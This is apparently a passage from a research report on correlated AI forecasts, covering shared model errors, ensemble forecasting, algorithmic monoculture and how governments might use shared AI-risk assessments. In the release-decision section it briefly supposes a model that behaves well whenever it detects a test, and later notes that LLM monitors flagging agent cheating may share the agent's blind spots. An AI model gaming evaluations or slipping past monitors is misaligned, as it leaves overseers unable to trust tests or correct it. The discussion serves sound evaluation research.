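Price movements can also amplify a reaction that many investors share. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates private investors who all take advice from one AI model. Their combined orders move prices, and the new prices feed into the next check of each investor's risk. If the first round of advice leads many investors to sell, the fall in prices can lead the model to recommend further sales.

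### Has a shared AI forecast moved a real market?

Nobody has yet traced a market event to a shared AI forecast. Some sudden falls have been connected with AI or automated trading, but either they had other causes or nobody has established what role shared forecasts played.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February 2026 that shares of wealth management firms had fallen because investors worried that AI could automate much of the industry. Investors shared this belief about AI, but they could have formed it from ordinary news. Ross and colleagues mention the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Trading algorithms reacted to each other during the crash, but a single large automated selling programme had put pressure on prices, and no language models were involved.

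The closest precedent may be August 2007, when many hedge funds with similar quantitative strategies lost money in the same few days. Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed a simple strategy of this kind and found that it would have lost nearly 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. They concluded that one or more funds had probably sold large holdings quickly, pushing down the value of similar holdings at other funds. But funds keep their holdings secret, so this explanation is an inference from prices.

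Shared AI forecasts would be at least as hard to detect. Investors rarely disclose what advice they received, and as Hansen and Lee note, traders may act alike only because their private information happens to agree. The harm might also be gradual, with no crash to investigate, if prices came to reflect less of what investors discover for themselves, as in Shimao's model.

AI outages offer one way to test whether AI advice affects share prices. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that compares how share prices respond to company news when ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are working and when they aren't. An outage cuts off many investors at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the companies in the news. If AI advice helps investors understand news, prices should adjust more slowly during outages. If it makes them overreact together,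 price movements during outages should be smaller and less likely to reverse.

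## Do different AI forecasters make the same mistakes, and do people adopt them?

Different AI forecasters share mistakes, though probably fewer than the best-known estimate suggests, and people adopt some of the mistakes of an AI that advises them. Much less is known about how this affects a whole group. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, so the main concern about a shared forecast is now whether other forecasters, human or AI, would have caught its mistakes, rather than whether it is accurate enough to deserve its influence.

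### How accurate are the best AI forecasters?

In the Metaculus tournament described in the second section, the ten best bots finished almost level with ten professionals in summer 2026. According to Wilson, the bots had trailed by 11.3 points per question two years earlier and by 1.25 points that spring. Professionals took six of the top ten places on the individual leaderboard, down from nine the season before.

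ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had extrapolated that this would happen in November. One system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, which no AI had done before.

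Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human forecasts all date from 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters and the AI systems never answered the same questions, so the institute has to adjust their scores for how hard the questions were. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

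On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so anyone who copies it will score as well as the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters scored worse than the price they received and that none reliably beat it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest, but their similar scores don't show how well either would do without seeing the market price.

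Live competitions avoid the problem of old human forecasts. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, 2026, a bot led the Summer Metaculus Cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. He considers it an open question whether AI is as good at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Officials often need conditional forecasts to compare the likely effects of different policies.

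### What does a correlation of 0.77 mean?

A second AI system offers a useful second opinion only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro tested this with three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs, and he concluded that the models act as "a single oracle with noise." The correlation barely changed when he left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

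But as the second section noted, yes-or-no questions create correlation by themselves. An unexpected outcome is bad luck for every forecaster at once, and this shared luck can have a very large effect. Suppose each forecast equals the true chance plus independent noise with a variance of 0.03, and the variance of outcomes around their true chances averages 0.15. The correlation between two forecasters' errors is then

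0.15 / (0.15 + 0.03) = 0.83

This is higher than Spiro's figure, even though these forecasters share no mistakes. They would also have an average squared error of 0.18, close to the 0.16 to 0.18 that the three models scored. Two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1.

The figure of 0.77 therefore doesn't prove that the models share mistakes, but Spiro's other results suggest that they do. The Metaculus community's average squared error on the same questions was only 0.084, so the outcomes were much more predictable than in the example. If we treat the community's forecasts as the true chances, luck accounts for about half of the variance in the models' errors, and the correlation between the remaining errors is roughly 0.5. Some of that correlation may come from shared ignorance, since the community could follow the news while the models saw only each question's title and background.

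Correlation also misses shared bias that affects every question equally, because it is calculated after subtracting each model's average error. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of this bias in place.

### A better way to measure shared mistakes

Researchers could compare each forecast with the best estimate available at the time, such as a market price, instead of with the outcome. They could then report the average difference for each model and the correlation between the models' differences. This would remove most of the error that the models share because of chance in the outcomes, but it would also hide any mistake the models share with the market.

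It would also help to calculate the same correlation for people who answered the same 568 questions. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research, so it isn't a fair comparison.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* how much such results depend on the baseline. They studied language models' answers to thousands of exam questions. The models agreed much more than their accuracy alone would predict, but most of this excess disappeared, and some of it reversed, once the researchers accounted for some questions being harder than others.

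However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of the same misconception just looks hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated, and the similarities appeared only after they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. A correlation therefore means little unless we know what it was compared with and which other models were included.

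For someone deciding whether to consult several models, it may be more useful to measure how much averaging them helps. For squared errors, the following is always true:

error of the average forecast = average error − average squared distance from the average forecast

If two models forecast an event at 60% and 80% and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 from their average of 70%, so the squared error of that average is lower by 0.1² = 0.01, at 0.09. If both forecasts had been 70%, averaging them would not have reduced the error.

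In the running example, the AI forecast typically misses by 10 points. Averaging three equally good forecasts would reduce this to 5.8 if their errors were independent, but only to 8.2 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, even the average of an unlimited number of forecasts would typically miss by 7.1.

### Do combinations of models forecast better?

Combining models usually helps, as long as they are reasonably accurate and different enough from each other. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested which five forecasts were best to average, drawing on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller model they had trained to forecast. They tried all 101 combinations with at most three forecasts from any one model. On their scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

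The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from GPT-5, Gemini and Grok. Removing Grok lowered the best available score by about 1.7 points, more than removing any other model, although Grok ranked third on its own. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could largely replace the other.

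Aitchison and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the forecasts with each other, so shared luck couldn't inflate it. But they chose the best combination using the same 113 questions they scored it on, which probably exaggerates its advantage. They also work for a company that builds AI forecasters.

Adding more models isn't enough if the new ones forecast poorly. In the Metaculus tournament, the team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, far more than the team of the ten best bots did.

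Combining the forecasts of two weaker models sometimes matches the accuracy of a stronger one. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, compared 70 models on ForecastBench in 16 overlapping groups. They paired models that were each less accurate than the best in their group, and used half of the questions to set each model's weight. On the other half, at least one pair matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups.

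That result is less impressive for someone who has to choose a pair in advance. Only 28% of the 1,121 pairs matched or beat the best model, and only 6% did when the researchers simply averaged the two forecasts. Closely related questions may also have ended up in both halves, which would make the learned weights look better than they are. Using three to five models instead of two brought little further improvement.

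Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that a learned combination of 15 models' forecasts gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', while a model's own accuracy had almost no effect on its weight. But the models had no internet access and forecast badly. A simple average of their forecasts had a squared error of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The learned combination scored 0.241, so most of its improvement over the simple average only brought the error down to 0.25.

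Models might also learn from each other's reasoning. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) put models in groups of three and showed each one the others' forecasts and arguments before it forecast again. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one model. The table shows log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily.

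| Group | Background information | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4%, while groups of copies did slightly worse. Only the change in the first row was statistically significant, and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after correcting for the four comparisons. The background information didn't improve the models' forecasts even before the discussion, so we can't tell from this experiment whether copies of one model would benefit from pooling useful evidence.

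Models may also become more alike as they improve. Jeddi and co-authors, cited by Peng and colleagues, found that as a model's forecasts become more accurate, they more closely resemble those of human crowds. This is partly unavoidable, since forecasts close to the truth are also close to each other.

### What happens to people who receive AI forecasts?

An AI's advice can affect how accurate individuals are, how much their answers differ and how accurate the group's average is, but these don't always improve together. Suppose many people make estimates that typically miss by 20 points, and a quarter of the variance in their errors comes from a mistake they all share. They all receive an AI forecast that typically misses by 10 points, and its error is unrelated to theirs.

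| Weight on the AI forecast | Typical individual miss | Typical distance from the group's average | Typical miss of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 17.3 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| 4/5 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

As with the joint fund in the second section, the best weight to give the AI is higher for individuals (four fifths) than for the group's average (half). A study that measured only individual accuracy would therefore encourage people to rely on the AI more than is best for the average. If the AI made the same mistake that people already share, the group's average would miss by 10 whatever weight people gave the AI.

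In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and co-authors reported an experiment on both individuals and groups, in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of an AI assistant. One version of the assistant was designed to forecast like a superforecaster, and another to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. A comparison group used an older model that gave no numerical predictions.

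Both newer assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the comparison group. One question had an unusually large effect on the results, and without it the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the assistants harmed collective accuracy by making people's forecasts more alike.

Six questions are too few to rule out that harm, because an AI could easily do well on all six and still mislead a whole group on another. Adding participants doesn't help to measure how often shared mistakes happen, because each mistake affects everyone who answers the question.

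People can pick up an AI's bias without noticing it. In a 2025 paper, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked participants whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Participants chose sad 53% of the time, and an algorithm trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. When new participants saw the algorithm's answers, the share of groups they judged sad rose from 50% to 56%. Seeing other people's answers had a smaller effect. The experiment shows how an AI can learn a small human bias, exaggerate it and pass it on to other people, although judging faces is very different from forecasting.

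An AI that argues for its answers can also mislead people. In another 2025 experiment by Schoenegger and co-authors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade people taking a quiz. It made them more accurate when it argued for correct answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. In both cases it was more persuasive than people paid to do the same.

But people often rely too little on good AI advice. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 review. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI. When the AI alone was better than people alone, human involvement tended to reduce accuracy. Players in the sixth section's matching games also gave an accurate public hint too little weight.

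*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* calculates that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will disagree with the rest on about 61% of questions, although the majority is almost always right. It also cites experiments in which people treated related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. People who consult several AI systems may therefore worry too much when good advisers disagree and be too reassured when advisers with the same weaknesses agree.

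### Have AI forecasts changed a forecasting community?

Spiro also looked for signs that AI had influenced the Metaculus community. On 179 questions already open when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, he compared the community's forecasts from shortly before the release with those from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' predictions. But those predictions also tended to point towards the eventual outcome, and the community would have moved that way anyway as news came in.

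After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the community had moved about 2% of the way towards the models, but the data are consistent with anything from a small move away to a move of about 7% of the way towards them. If the true effect was 2%, a study like his had only about a 23% chance of detecting it.

The timing makes the test even weaker. Few forecasters had used a chatbot for long by February 2023, and those who had were using older models than the three that Spiro tested. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the community forecast is a median, which changes little if only a minority copy an AI. Spiro found no fall in the variance of the community's forecasts, but this is the variance across questions, so it can't show whether individual forecasters began to agree more on the same question.

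The models may have learned some of their biases from people. Before ChatGPT was released, the community's forecasts already tended to be too high or too low on the same topics as the models', with a correlation of 0.87. But this figure is based on only five topics, so it could easily be a coincidence.

### Is it bad for everyone to use the same algorithm?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that this can leave them all worse off, even if the shared algorithm is the most accurate one available and everyone chooses it freely. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate shared one.

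Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to a firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 59.8% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire. (In this invented case, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a firm's own ranking half as likely, and makes the shared ranking 0.46 times as likely.)

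| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own ranking** | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| **Firm uses the shared ranking** | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 61.8 instead of the 62.1 it would get if both used their own rankings. The firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list. With its own ranking, it would reassess the remaining candidates and might notice a good one that the shared ranking had underrated.

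The loss here is less than half a point, and it disappears if the shared ranking puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. The argument therefore applies mainly when the shared algorithm is only slightly better than the independent ones it replaces.

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They first respond to the common complaint that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. They argue that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms rank candidates, so the same number of people end up without work, though not necessarily the same people. If one firm rejects the runner-up on a shared list, the next firm may hire that person.

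This reply doesn't apply to governments preparing for AI incidents, because the number of governments that can fail isn't fixed. A shared forecast that is too low could leave all five unprepared in the same year, with no neighbour able to help.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously, but they give three reasons to think it is limited. People and algorithms already make many of the same mistakes, so separate systems are less independent than they are in the models. Firms can also profit by looking for good candidates whom the shared algorithm misses. Finally, they cite a 2025 result by Kleinberg and co-authors that when firms are free to choose their sources, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as what they achieve. That limit may be reassuring for hiring, but it would still allow very large losses in decisions about catastrophes.

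Their third reason is that everyone could share a combination of many algorithms. They simulated firms choosing from 1,000 candidates. Firms that all used the average of many independent assessments hired slightly better people than firms that each used their own assessment, and firms that shared a single assessment did worst. Sharing is therefore not a problem in itself, but somebody has to produce the independent assessments. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this would always be practical, because collecting separate data is expensive and each additional source may add little.

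They think the strongest objection is that a shared system may stop people from trying things that look unpromising. They simulated 1,000 people choosing, one after another, between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picked the option with the better record so far. If the better option had bad luck early on, people stopped choosing it, so its record could not recover. This happened less often when people belonged to separate groups that kept their own records, because the same bad luck rarely affected every group.

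A forecast that rated one kind of AI incident as very unlikely could have the same effect if all five governments then stopped testing for it.

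## What does this mean for policymakers deciding on AI risk?

The value of a shared forecast depends on what policymakers are deciding. It can help most when governments or companies all have to accept the same limits, because none of them wants to hold back alone. It is riskiest when policymakers choose which safety research to fund, since one forecast can lead them all to pick the same project. When they judge whether an AI model is dangerous, a good forecast helps if they add it to their own evidence but can do harm if they stop collecting that evidence.

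### Which assessments do policymakers share now?

People, not AI systems, write the best-known shared assessments of AI risk. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* gave UN members a common starting point for talks in Geneva. Its central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel's next annual report will inform a second round of talks in May 2027. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has served a similar purpose since 2025. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so governments shouldn't treat the two reports as fully independent opinions.

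The panel argues for a common assessment on the grounds that governments are making important decisions with conflicting evidence that often doesn't reflect local conditions, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Many countries have no specialists who can test advanced models, so a common assessment would have little local evidence to crowd out.

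Expert forecasts are less uniform. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If one government relied on the AI experts and another on the superforecasters, their starting estimates would differ by a factor of about eight.

Officials also consult AI systems, usually in private. In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion. The same year, *New Scientist* obtained records of questions that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. Neither example concerns AI risk, and they don't show how many officials ask chatbots about it or whether the answers change their decisions.

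The two kinds of assessment can also mix. If officials in five capitals ask the same chatbot to summarise the UN report, they may all miss the same caveat in the original.

### One chart with many readers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces one of the most influential assessments, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AI agents attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

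Many people read too much into METR's chart. METR points out that even an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do a professional's daily work, because METR's test tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on the chart with what OpenAI and Google reported about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. But ministers who read the chart as a forecast of ordinary research work could all be very wrong.

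Such errors are easier to judge when converted into time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that error equals about four months of progress, which would rarely change a government's plans. A 33-fold gap equals about 18 months, or more if Naam is right that horizons inside the companies are growing more slowly.

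A steady doubling of time horizons doesn't necessarily mean steady progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human completion time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

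These criticisms also show an advantage of sharing. METR publishes its data, so outsiders could find the weak points within months. A ministry's confidential analysis might have the same flaws for years without anyone noticing.

### Is this model too dangerous to release?

Governments already make this kind of judgement. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities.

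Suppose five national institutes each test a new model and decide whether it is dangerous. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so a majority vote is right 84% of the time. An AI forecaster that is right 80% of the time then publishes its verdict. It is more accurate than any single institute, but if all five adopt its verdict, the group is right only 80% of the time.

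The group does best if the five institutes keep testing and someone combines their verdicts with the forecast. An institute's verdict shifts the odds by a factor of 7/3 and the forecast shifts them by a factor of 4, so the forecast carries as much weight as about 1.6 institutes. The best rule, which is right 88% of the time, is to follow the institutes if at least four of them agree and the forecast if they split three to two.

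The next table shows what happens if some institutes stop testing and only repeat the forecast.

| Institutes still making their own judgement | Accuracy of the combined verdict |
|---|---|
| 5 | 88% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 1 or 0 | 80% |

The forecast improves on the original 84% only if at least three institutes keep working independently. A single remaining institute cannot change this decision, because the forecast always outweighs it.

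The table assumes that everyone knows which institutes are repeating the forecast. If all five repeat it secretly, a minister who sees six matching verdicts might put the odds that they are right at 277 to 1, when the real odds are 4 to 1.

Errors may also be correlated without any copying. For example, one case in ten might mislead all five institutes and the forecaster, perhaps because the model behaves well whenever it detects a test. If each source's overall accuracy is unchanged, the accuracy of the combined verdict falls only slightly, to 86%. But all six are now wrong together in 10% of cases, compared with about one in 2,000 when their errors were independent, and about three in ten of their unanimous verdicts are wrong.

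Those joint failures matter more when a mistake can't be undone. A government can lift a restriction, as the United States later did with Anthropic's models, but it can't recall a model once people around the world have copied it. Suppose releasing a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as holding back a safe one, and that before any testing the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Release then makes sense only if testing lowers the chance of danger from 50% to below 10%.

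A forecast that the model is safe leaves a 20% chance of danger, so a government with only the forecast would have to hold back every model. If three of the five institutes also find the model safe, the chance of danger falls to 9.7%, which is just low enough to release it. With the forecast and all five institutes' verdicts, the government would hold back about 30% of safe models instead of all of them, and would release about 3.5% of dangerous ones. A company that wants a quick release therefore has its own reason to want several independent testers.

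### When everyone has to accept the same limit

Companies and countries each have more reason to limit AI development when others do too, because one that slows down alone may just fall behind. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio said that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but describe themselves as locked in a race.

Independent judgement can prevent action that everyone needs, for example when five governments will adopt a limit only if all five are convinced that the danger is real.

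| What each government relies on | All five act when the danger is real | All five act when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Its own institute | 17% | 0.2% |
| The shared forecast | 80% | 20% |
| The forecast and all five institutes, pooled | 88% | 12% |

Governments that rely on their own institutes almost never impose an unnecessary limit, but they fail to act on five out of six real dangers. If action required only four of the five governments, they would still act on only 53% of real dangers. A shared forecast makes joint action far more likely, both when the danger is real and when it is not. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an unnecessary limit does compared with missing a real danger. If the danger is a catastrophe and the limit only delays some products, the shared forecast is clearly better than five separate opinions.

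Pooling all the evidence is even better in this table, but it takes time because institutes have to share findings that may be secret and governments have to agree on how to weigh them. The UN panel warns that governments may miss their chance to act if they wait for clear evidence. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about sevenfold between the July 2026 talks and the May 2027 talks.

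Pooling raises the share of real dangers that governments act on from 80% to 88%, but it takes time. If more than about 9% of real dangers would do their damage before governments finished pooling, they would prevent more harm by following the forecast immediately. This rough estimate leaves out false alarms, which pooling reduces, so a government that worries about unnecessary limits would accept a somewhat longer wait.

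### Perplexity as a shared limit

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a joint limit of this kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

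They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of its training. At each point in a passage that wasn't in its training data, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower value of either means better predictions.

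OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss on this code as about 0.99, and reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. That drop means the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

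Perplexity is a measurement rather than a forecast, but companies would use it as a shared sign of danger. It is well suited to coordination because it is a single number that a company can calculate before the later stages of training make the model more capable. If every company published it, each could see whether its rivals were approaching the limit too. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this set it back against competitors. A company would find such a pause easier to justify if it could see others pausing as well.

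The speed of AI progress is another argument for agreeing soon. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If companies set a limit 0.05 below the current loss, they would have more than two years to prepare at the old rate but less than four months at the new one.

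On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he also argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This later stage of training rewards a model for good results, and loss doesn't measure the capabilities it adds. GPT-4o and o1, for example, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

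History supports the first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in that period came from training done after pretraining and from models that reason before answering. Companies that had watched only perplexity would all have missed it.

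A limit on loss could also make that blind spot larger. If companies have to stop pretraining at the limit, the obvious way to compete is to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Every company would have the same incentive, so the whole industry might take on more of the risk that its shared metric doesn't measure.

The scores aren't yet comparable either, because each company uses its own code and its own way of dividing text into tokens. Two equally good models can have different losses per token if one divides the same passage into fewer tokens. For example, if the first model has a loss of 0.76 and the second uses 10% fewer tokens, the second has a loss of 0.84, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens. A rule that made companies stop when their loss fell below 0.80 would stop the first company but not the second. A company could also keep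 its loss above the limit by choosing harder text for its test.

The proposal still has some use despite these problems. Mowshowitz argues that comparisons between companies can wait, because the first thing to watch is how each company's own scores change. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity a natural measure to track and limit. Companies may be able to coordinate on a number that contains little information about danger, as with the coin toss in the third section. But companies can influence their own scores, which nobody could do with the coin.

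People can also agree on a yardstick and still disagree about the limit. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post does discuss outside checks, including evaluators who work inside the companies. Without checks, a company might expect its rivals to cheat and decide to cheat first, like the Argentine banks that cut their lending because they expected other lenders to.

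### Choosing research and trying out rules

Investments in safety research are usually closer to strategic substitutes, so if one government is already funding a promising approach, a second may contribute more by funding something else.

Suppose a shared forecast gives five approaches chances of success of 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%, and one government's money is enough to test each of them. If five governments all fund the favourite, they have a 30% chance of finding something that works. If they each fund a different approach, and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance is 68%. Funding different approaches also protects them if the forecast is wrong. If the favourite's true chance is only 10%, they have a 10% chance of success if they all fund it and a 58% chance if they fund all five approaches.

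The problem in this example comes from each government choosing the approach that looks best without knowing what the others will fund, not from the forecast itself. The same list of probabilities could help them divide up the work. Some research also needs more money than one government can provide. If an approach works only with three funders, five governments that each fund a different approach will achieve nothing. A shared forecast could help them choose where to combine their money.

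Countries can learn which new AI regulations work better by trying different ones. If one country requires companies to report AI incidents within a day and another gives them a month, officials can compare what they learn. They lose that comparison if a shared assessment leads every country to choose a month. But when rules differ, companies have to follow several sets of them, and some may move risky work to the most lenient country. Trying different rules therefore makes more sense for incident reporting and testing methods than for a limit that fails if one country doesn't adopt it.

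### Who can check an assessment of AI risk?

Most of the calculations above assume that we know how accurate each source is. A weather forecaster can learn this within months, but forecasts of AI catastrophes have almost no outcomes to check. We would need about 120 resolved questions to distinguish a forecaster who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% standard). Even a long record is little help for rare disasters. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 1% and another at 0.1%, ten years without a disaster would favour the second by only about 1.1 to 1.

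Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, and some have been badly wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, so a government that consulted both would have gained little protection from the error. One question can't show that their forecasts of extinction are also too low, but it is a reason to doubt that agreement between experts is enough to rely on.

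AI systems now help to assess other AI systems, which creates another way for errors to spread. METR uses language models to flag test runs in which an agent may have cheated, and people then review the flagged runs. The reviewers can correct false alarms, but they may never see a run that the language model failed to flag. If the assessor and the agent come from the same model family, the assessor might share the weakness it is supposed to detect.

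AI is also still poor at some of this work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI's strong record on ordinary forecasting questions is therefore weak evidence that it can decide what to test in a new model.

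The companies that build AI often control the evidence about its risks. A ministry that asks a chatbot how dangerous advanced AI is will get its answer from a product of the industry it wants to judge, and it can't easily rule out bias. Human assessors also depend on the companies for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share METR's main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

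Such an assessment can still influence many people. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says this assessment led many people to expect rapid AI progress sooner.

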